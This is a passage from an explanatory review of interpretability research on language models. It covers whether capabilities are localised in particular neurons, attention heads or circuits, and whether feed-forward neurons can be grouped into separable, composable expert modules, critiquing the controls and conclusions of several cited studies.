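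The large drops in accuracy also overstate how much the model needs these neurons. A neuron that takes its value from the alternative problem supplies evidence for the wrong answer, which hurts accuracy more than supplying no evidence. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with the neurons set to their average values or to zero.

| Domain | Values from the alternative problem | Average values | Zero |
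|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The figures are points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain. Replacing the neurons' activations with zeros or averages lowers accuracy on tasks in other domains by less than one point, so the separation between domains remains when the method changes. But the model keeps most of its ability on a task without the neurons chosen for a related one, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information, or because the two tasks rely on partly different neurons.

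### What paired problems leave out

Neuron A in the first table scored zero because it was equally active on both problems. A neuron that recognises addition problems, keeps the text grammatical or prepares the model to answer with a number also scores zero if its activation is the same whether the second number is 15 or 16. Subtracting the activations therefore excludes all such neurons before the tasks are compared.

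This method helps find the neurons that carry a particular distinction, and it keeps resident neurons from filling every list. But like the functionality score, it can miss neurons that every ability uses, so a 3% overlap between domains isn't an estimate of how much of the network they share. It would miss even keystone neurons if they behave alike on both versions of a problem.

Scoring neurons only at the last token narrows the search further, because the scores leave out essential work that neurons did at earlier tokens. By the last token, the model has already processed the operands or the description of the scene, and attention has carried the results forward.

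### Reasoning, wording or format?

Tasks within a domain share vocabulary, so neurons that respond to words about people or materials might produce the same grouping. Han and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways.

First, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time in language, but at most 9% of the time in each of the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times as high as overlap between domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05) when they left out the language tasks. They conclude that the grouping appears only where a model can do the tasks.

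The GPT-2 result shows that the method doesn't automatically produce four clear groups. However, a model that barely distinguishes two problems can't have many neurons that respond to the difference, so the control partly tests whether GPT-2 can distinguish them. Han and colleagues also say that GPT-2's grouping was an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the lowest effect size they report for a large model, 0.68, is only about twice GPT-2's 0.37. A more informative control would use a large model on problems that it understands but gets wrong.

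Second, they grouped the 46 tasks by the similarity of their text. The adjusted Rand index measures how well a grouping matches the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of textual similarity, a network trained to compare the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39, and a comparison of word counts scored 0.12.

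In a regression, two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their text would predict, whichever measure of similarity was used. The coefficient for being in the same domain was 0.38 to 0.47 with the simpler measures but 0.14 with the comparison of sentence meanings. So similarity in meaning may account for much of the overlap, but it doesn't account for all of it.

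Neither control fully accounts for format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two worked examples followed by a one-word answer. All the arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that help choose between number tokens could matter to all of them. Some tasks are also very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and eight of the arithmetic tasks are versions of the same sums in digits or in words. The average overlap within a domain would probably be lower if each task tested a clearly different skill. Comparing only arithmetic tasks with code tasks, or agreement tasks with word-meaning tasks, would test the larger domains more directly.

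The domains are partly conjecture. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so they assigned tasks to brain networks based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general.

### Is there a language network?

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by looking for regions that are more active when people read sentences than when they read lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) applied this contrast, called a localiser, to language models and selected the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words. Setting those units to zero impaired the models' language, and the units' activations predicted human brain activity better than those of random units did. Han and colleagues reported that the approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

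Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, dispute that these experiments show a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A localiser that selects units by differences in activation tends to pick these, and disturbing them can ruin a model, so it might have found units that the model needs for every task. Testing tasks unrelated to language would help to separate the two explanations. Han and colleagues later found selective damage in language tasks, which is better evidence on this point.

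Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits, meaning sets of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. They compared five tasks that depend on correct grammar and word choice, such as subject-verb agreement, with five that depend on knowledge or on following a situation, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple. They ran all ten tasks on five models, including the base versions of Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. For each task, they took the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried values from the alternative problem.

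These circuits contained, on average, between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.15 between two language tasks, 0.11 between two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between a language task and one of the others. So the circuits for language tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the rest. Differences in size lower these figures, since a circuit with 0.7% of the connections can't have a similarity above about 0.24 with one that has 3%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

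Hanna and colleagues did find a division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for language tasks did better on other language tasks than on the remaining tasks, and circuits for the remaining tasks did better on each other's tasks than on language tasks. Measures of overlap and performance can give different results because some connections matter more than others. Two circuits of 100 connections that share ten have a similarity of only 0.05, but if those ten account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit can do much of the other's task.

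A method that treats each feed-forward layer as one component can't distinguish neurons within a layer, which is where Han and colleagues found the strong separation of language in the 46-task study. Their models were also at least three times larger, and their language tasks were more alike. These differences may explain why the two results seem at odds. For smaller models, the safer conclusion is that language tasks share some mechanisms but don't have a single circuit of their own.

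### Capabilities in attention heads

A search of feed-forward neurons misses what attention contributes, which is a great deal for some capabilities. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that particular capabilities depend on. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately would take 1,024 evaluations.

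They needed only 100 to 400. In each evaluation, they set a different random group of heads to zero and measured accuracy on the task. They then fitted the results with a sum of separate effects:

accuracy ≈ β₀ + x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x_N z_N

Here zⱼ is 1 if head j was removed in that evaluation and 0 if it was kept, xⱼ is the estimated effect of removing head j, and β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model. If accuracy drops to about 45% whenever head 7 is removed and stays near 80% otherwise, the fit assigns the loss to head 7, even though no evaluation removed it alone. With fewer evaluations than heads, many sets of effects would fit equally well, so the method adds a penalty on the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. The method works only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

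The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Bair and colleagues removed the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects. The general score is the average of four multiple-choice tests.

| Capability | Llama-3.1-8B, this capability | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen2.5-7B, this capability | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
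| Python programming | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

Disabling the heads chosen on one mathematics test also lowered performance on another, and the same held for programming, so the heads weren't tied to a single dataset. In Llama, two heads accounted for 35 of the 40.6 points lost in mathematics. Earlier work had found that one of them attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They may therefore pass the numbers to neurons elsewhere that add them. This would fit both Bair's result and the arithmetic neurons of Han and colleagues, and would mean that addition depends on the heads and the neurons together.

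Bair and colleagues describe the attention heads they identified as necessary but not sufficient, because a model that kept only these heads and lost most of the others performed poorly. Some heads, which they call universal, were important for nearly everything. Removing one of these from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. They excluded universal heads from the lists for particular capabilities, which makes the capabilities look more separate than they are in the whole model.

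They also report that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. The Llama results for mathematics and programming mostly fit this, but among the Qwen2.5 models, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, lost the fewest points in mathematics (23.3, compared with 31.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model).

An attention head that matters for a test may be handling the test's format rather than its subject. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, both on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and on a general knowledge test. Both tests are multiple-choice, and the models kept their other language abilities. If Bair and colleagues had used only the questions about hazards, they might have concluded that the head stores dangerous knowledge.

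### Finding a place and changing it

The best place to change an ability can differ from the place where a causal test finds it, even for a single fact. Causal tracing adds noise inside a model to find the layers that matter for recalling a fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this method did not identify the feed-forward layers where editing the fact worked best.

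This also weakens a common test of localisation, in which researchers change the chosen component and check that the model behaves as expected. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful change doesn't show that the component was necessary for it, or that a change elsewhere would have worked less well. For example, changing a single neuron stopped Llama from naming state capitals, but this doesn't establish that knowledge of capitals is stored in that neuron.

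Removing a component can improve an ability. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal helped. They chose the heads using one set of examples and tested the effect of removing them on another. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3 and from 68.0% to 74.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the same Llama model, accuracy on Python problems rose from 47.8% to 53.0%.

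They explain how training could produce such heads with a small artificial model that learns two tasks. The inputs include a number U, which is +1 or −1 at random. Task A requires the model to ignore U, while task B requires it to add 2U to the answer. If the model adds wU in both cases, the average squared errors are

task A: w², task B: (2 − w)²

Training on both tasks equally gives w = 1, with an error of 1 on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their model, training can put this compromise in a single head. Removing the head sets w to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4. A researcher who tested only task B would call it a head for task B, and one who tested only task A would call it a defect, although it is part of the model's best solution for both tasks together.

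## Can neurons be grouped into separable modules?

Neurons that matter for coding may not form a separable module, because they may depend on other neurons and serve other tasks too. Researchers have looked for modules by sorting all the neurons in a layer into groups, known as experts, and testing what each group does. Neurons with similar functions end up in the same expert more often than expected by chance. In one such test, however, the most important experts mattered for many tasks. There is also little evidence that groups can be separated and recombined.

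### Dividing a trained layer into experts

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons, so anyone can split it into experts:

FFN(x) = E₁(x) + E₂(x) + … + E_k(x)

where each E is the sum over the neurons in one group. The total is exact however the neurons are grouped, even at random, so the fact that a layer can be divided tells us nothing. A division becomes interesting if the model still works when only a few experts run on each token.

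Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tried this with T5 models, which have plain ReLU layers. They made experts of 32 neurons each, so a layer of T5-Large, with 4,096 neurons, has 128 experts. One method grouped neurons with similar input weights. Another grouped neurons that are active together, measured by

co-activation(n, m) = Σ aₙ(x) × aₘ(x), over the inputs x on which both activations are positive

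Suppose that over three tokens neuron A has activations of 2, 0 and 1, neuron B has 1, 0 and 3, and neuron C has 0, 4 and 0. A and B have a co-activation of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, while C has 0 with either of them. An algorithm that keeps strongly connected neurons together would put A and B in one expert and C in another. A resident neuron is a problem for this method because it has a high co-activation with almost every other neuron but has to go into a single expert.

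The last part is a router, which uses the hidden state to predict the total positive activation in each expert. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest predicted totals.

### How much the grouping matters

The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large when it runs 20% of its feed-forward neurons. SST-2 tests whether a review is positive, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension. The "ideal" choice takes the experts with the highest actual activation, which requires computing the whole layer first.

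| Groups and choice of experts | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Co-activation groups, trained router | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random groups, trained router | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Co-activation groups, ideal choice | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random groups, ideal choice | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |

With co-activation groups and a trained router, the model keeps at least 97% of its accuracy on each test. With random groups it keeps at least 92%, and it comes within about two points of the intact model when the choice of groups is ideal. Zhang, Lin and colleagues take results like the 97% result as confirmation that the layers contain functional partitions, but the random-group results show that most of the surviving accuracy comes from sparse activation, not the grouping.

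Random groups work surprisingly well. On 90% of inputs, T5-Large activates fewer than 5% of its neurons. If 5% were active and scattered at random, about four-fifths of all groups of 32 would contain at least one active neuron, so running only a fifth of the groups would miss many of them. The model evidently works without most of the neurons it misses. Grouping by co-activation helps mainly by making it easier for the router to choose the right groups. On RACE, it adds four points with a trained router but less than one when the groups are chosen ideally.

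The experiment also can't show whether different capabilities use different neurons, because the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 for each task and built the co-activation groups and the router from that task's data. Even within review classification, the experts of a smaller T5 were used very unevenly. When a fifth of them ran at a time, some ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%.

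### Testing whether specialised neurons cluster

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, later compared many functions within one model. It studied a T5 that had not been fine-tuned for any of the tasks, and Switch Transformer, a relative of T5 with experts built into every second layer, where each token uses one expert. Both models had 16 experts per layer, which in T5 came from MoEfication.

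They defined 576 "sub-functions", each a test with two possible answers. Of these, 529 involve distinguishing two senses of a word, 39 involve judging whether a statement of a certain kind, such as a fact relating two entities, is true, and eight come from sentence-classification tasks. For each sub-function, they took every neuron's highest activation in each text, measured how well it predicted the answer, and listed the 1% of neurons in the layer whose activations predicted it best.

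If experts had nothing to do with function, these neurons would be scattered among them at random. Take a layer of 3,072 neurons in 16 experts of 192. The best 1% is about 31 neurons, and an expert should contain 31 × 192 / 3,072 = 1.9 of them on average. The probability that it contains exactly r is

P(r) = C(31, r) × C(3,041, 192 − r) / C(3,072, 192)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Getting seven or more has a probability of about 0.0025, and eight or more about 0.0005. The study's cut-off was 0.001, so an expert would need eight. It would then have a quarter of the specialised neurons in a sixteenth of the layer, which is well above chance. Yet 184 of its 192 neurons would not be on the list, so "an expert for this function" would be a generous description.

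When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested each sub-function separately, an average of 3 to 4% of T5's experts passed, or about one expert in every two layers, compared with 0.1% of random groups. In Switch Transformer, 10 to 14% passed, or about two experts per layer. Neurons cluster by function in both models, but much more strongly in Switch Transformer, which engineers divided into experts in advance.

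Their main test adds up the counts for all sub-functions of one kind. With eight tasks, the expected total per expert is 15.5. The calculation treats the lists as independent, although the same neuron can be on several of them. If all eight lists contained the same 31 neurons, a random group with just four of these would have a total of 32 and pass easily, and about one random group in eight has four or more. The share of random groups that pass is therefore the proper baseline, and for word senses it is high:

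| Kind of function | T5, random groups | T5, MoEfication groups | Switch, random groups | Switch, its own experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25% | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Facts | 6% | 21% | 5% | 26% |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12% | 0.3% | 22% |

Neurons for facts and tasks clearly cluster, but for word senses, the grouping shows little more than random groups do. In T5, some clustering is almost guaranteed, because MoEfication groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, and neurons that predict the same answer tend to do so. This objection doesn't apply to Switch Transformer, whose experts formed during training.

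The three kinds of function also share neurons. Lists of neurons for the same kind of function overlapped most, but lists for facts and lists for tasks also shared far more neurons than they did in untrained models, where the overlap was about the 1% expected by chance. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons serve both functions well, and that their categories may not match how functions are divided within Transformers.

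### Do experts form before neurons?

To see when the clusters appear, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by the average predictive ability of their neurons, then compared each ranking with the next by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The expert rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the rankings of single neurons took about 75%. The researchers conclude that coarse modular structure forms first and the functions of single neurons develop later.

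An average over many neurons is less noisy than a single neuron, so it should settle earlier anyway. The researchers checked this with random groups, which settled later than the experts did. This only partly removes the doubt, because random groups have nearly equal averages and tiny changes can reorder them. T5's experts also came from grouping the neurons of the finished model, so the analysis traced only groups that existed at the end. A high correlation between neighbouring copies is also compatible with slow drift over the remaining 170,000 steps.

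### Experts from the gates of Llama and Qwen

MoEfication needs ReLU, so it doesn't directly apply to Llama or Mistral. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, work with SwiGLU layers as they are and take the groups from the gates. Their method requires no training:

1. Run the model on five examples from each of several dozen tasks, and record each neuron's average gate output, Swish(x·gᵢ).
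2. Measure how much each neuron varies between tasks by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.
3. Decide how many of the layer's 64 experts will be shared, meaning that they run on every token. If r is the proportion of neurons with a coefficient above 0.6, the shared proportion is 0.7 − 0.5r.
4. Fill the shared experts with the neurons that are most active on average, and cluster the rest into equal-sized experts by their activation patterns.
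5. For each token, run the remaining experts whose average gate weights best match the hidden state.

A neuron whose gate averages 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 on three tasks has a coefficient of variation of 0.04, while one that averages 3, 0.1 and 0.1 has a coefficient of 1.3. If 40% of a layer's neurons have a coefficient above 0.6, half of its 64 experts are shared. To skip 25% of the layer, the model runs the 32 shared experts and the best 16 of the other 32. However, the coefficient determines only the number of shared experts. Their neurons are chosen for high activity, so a neuron that fires very strongly in translation and nowhere else could end up in a shared expert, which runs for every task.

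The table compares average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. For the second row, Zhao and colleagues dropped the neurons with the smallest gate outputs one by one on each token. LLM-Pruner is an older method that permanently removes parts of the model.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| 50% skipped, neuron by neuron | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| 25% skipped, in whole experts (ExpertWeaver) | 60.4% | 67.0% |
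| 25% removed permanently (LLM-Pruner) | 48.2% | 65.0% |

ExpertWeaver beat the other methods that remove or skip whole blocks, including CMoE, a similar conversion that reached 57.2% in Llama. The second row is better evidence about modules. Skipping half the neurons one by one lowered Llama's score by 4.6 points, while skipping a quarter of them in blocks lowered it by 12.4. The neurons that a token needs therefore seem to be spread over many experts. If they were grouped into a few, skipping in blocks would lower the score only slightly more. Part of the drop may be due to the router, since a better one might choose more suitable blocks.

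The evidence that these experts match capabilities is indirect. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, related tasks had similar activation patterns, and Zhao and colleagues used such patterns to form the experts. But similar patterns across thousands of neurons don't show that any one expert serves translation, or that switching it off would harm translation and little else. The sample tasks include translation and summarisation but have no category for coding or mathematics. When the researchers formed the experts from general web text instead of these tasks, Qwen's average score fell only from 67.0% to 65.8%, so any task structure in the experts contributes little to the scores.

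ExpertWeaver is better understood as a way to save computation. After further training on 200 billion tokens, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that runs 16 of its 64 experts averaged 63.5% on eight tests, compared with 72.5% for the original. It handled 21% more requests per second on an Nvidia A100 chip and 6% more on an H100. We can't infer the original model's structure from this version, because the further training changed the experts and rewarded the router for spreading tokens evenly among them.

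### Specificity

A group of neurons is specific if it matters for one function and has little effect on others. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues divided each layer of T5 into 96 groups of neurons, called experts, and ranked them by how well they predicted the answers in four tasks together. Adding random noise to the activations of the top 10% in the last four layers, about 3% of all the model's experts, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to random guessing.

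That is a large effect for a small part of the network, but the experts resemble resident neurons more than modules for a single task. Ranking experts by their sum over four tasks favours those useful for all four, and accuracy also fell on five tasks not used in the ranking.

Once more than 6% of neurons were disturbed, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons. The researchers infer that neurons within an expert cooperate. But they compared the experts with selected and random neurons, not with randomly chosen experts, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from disturbing neurons in blocks.

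A better test would remove the experts for one capability at a time and measure the damage to every other capability. The attribution-based neuron lists of Han and colleagues passed a test of this kind, but those lists don't divide a layer into groups. An invented example shows what the results for two groups of experts might look like, in points of accuracy lost:

| Experts removed | Coding | Translation |
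|---|---|---|
| Coding experts | 30 | 2 |
| Translation experts | 3 | 25 |
| Both | 60 | 27 |

Each group looks specific to its task when removed alone, but removing both lowers coding performance by 60 points, almost twice the sum of the separate losses. The translation experts must have been contributing to coding once the coding experts were removed, so the two groups are not independent.

### Independence

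An experiment on Switch Transformer gives some evidence on whether experts are independent. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues identified the functional experts for each task, which contain more neurons specialised for that task than expected by chance. They limited the model's last four expert layers either to these experts or to an equal number of others, then trained parts of each version on 128 examples of the task. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 73.2% with all experts, 74.5% with only the functional ones, and 72.8% with only the others.

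The functional experts are therefore separable, since they could work without the other experts in their layers. But without the functional experts, the model lost less than half a point, and on two of the seven tasks it did slightly better than the unrestricted model. After a little training, other experts could evidently provide the same ability.

Dividing a feed-forward layer can also change what the rest of the model does. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained tiny one-layer Transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. One version had a dense feed-forward layer of 256 neurons, while another split the same number of neurons into four experts of 64 and ran one expert per token. All versions solved the task perfectly when intact. The researchers then set the whole feed-forward layer's output to zero, so any digits the model still got right had to come from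 attention and the input itself.

| Feed-forward layer during training | Digits correct without it |
|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons | 11.9% |
| Dense, 64 neurons | 23.7% |
| Four experts, two per token | 18.7% |
| Four experts, one per token, learned router | 44.3% |
| Four experts, one per token, frozen random router | 49.1% |

The models with one expert per token relied much more on attention. A narrower layer accounts for about 12 points of the increase, and Smithline and Mascioli attribute the other 21 to the division into experts. A router frozen at its random starting values had about the same effect as one that learned. Since a frozen router can't adapt its choices to the task, the rest of the network must have adapted to an arbitrary division. So a model can depend on how its experts are divided even if the division doesn't follow any natural boundary between skills.

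The shift depended on the task. It was small for addition modulo 113, which attention alone can't compute, and absent for counting how often each symbol occurred. The models are very small, and the researchers don't claim that the numbers carry over to large ones. The result concerns models trained with experts, so it doesn't apply to MoEfication, which leaves the rest of a finished model unchanged. It could apply if a model like ExpertWeaver's is trained further, and some of the experts' computation might then move to other parts of the model.

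A second finding is relevant to Llama and Mistral, which use gated layers. Smithline and Mascioli studied models that had learned addition modulo 113. Such models represent numbers as frequencies, and they measured how far each neuron responded to a single frequency. The average was 0.34 in plain layers and 0.17 in gated ones, though this varied a lot between training runs. The gated models had the same structure, but in combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. If large gated models are similar, sorting single neurons into separate experts may split up the combinations that matter.

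### Composability

MoEfication recombines groups of neurons in a weak sense, because it selects different experts from the same layer for each input. A stronger test would combine groups with known functions and check whether the combination behaves as expected from those functions.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, come closer to this with groups that can share neurons. They record a layer's activations as a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it by a product:

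A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z represents a group by listing how strongly each neuron takes part in it. Y gives the strength of each group on each token and can't be negative, so groups can only add to each other. The method keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z. If the group for "Monday" is (2, 1, 0) and the group for "Tuesday" is (2, 0, 1), they share the first neuron and each has one of its own. With experts, the first neuron would have to belong to one day or the other.

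In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than three-quarters of the groups responded more strongly to new sentences about their concept than to neutral ones. Strengthening a group also steered the model's text towards the concept, often more effectively than strengthening sparse autoencoder features did. When the researchers applied the method again to its own results, groups for narrow concepts, such as JavaScript and Python, merged into a group for programming. This group still falls short of a coding module, since writing about programming is much easier than writing a program that works.

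Shafran and colleagues tested this directly in GPT-2 Large by separating the neurons common to all seven weekday groups from those that belonged to only one. Strengthening the common neurons raised the scores of all seven weekday names, by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. The two parts have complementary effects, one promoting weekdays in general and the other selecting a particular day. But the researchers strengthened them separately, so the experiment doesn't show that combining the common neurons with Friday's own reliably produces "Friday".

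Moving a module from one model to another would be harder. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that modules might one day let people combine models with different architectures, but their experiments stay within single models. Although the hidden states of Llama and Mistral have the same length, each model learned separately what the numbers in them represent, so a coding expert copied from one to the other would probably respond to the wrong things.

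A fairer first test would use two models fine-tuned from the same base, because their hidden states should still be similar. One could copy the coding experts from a version trained on code into a general chatbot, then check whether the chatbot wrote more working programs and still translated as well as before. Copying an equal number of randomly chosen experts would show whether the choice of group mattered.
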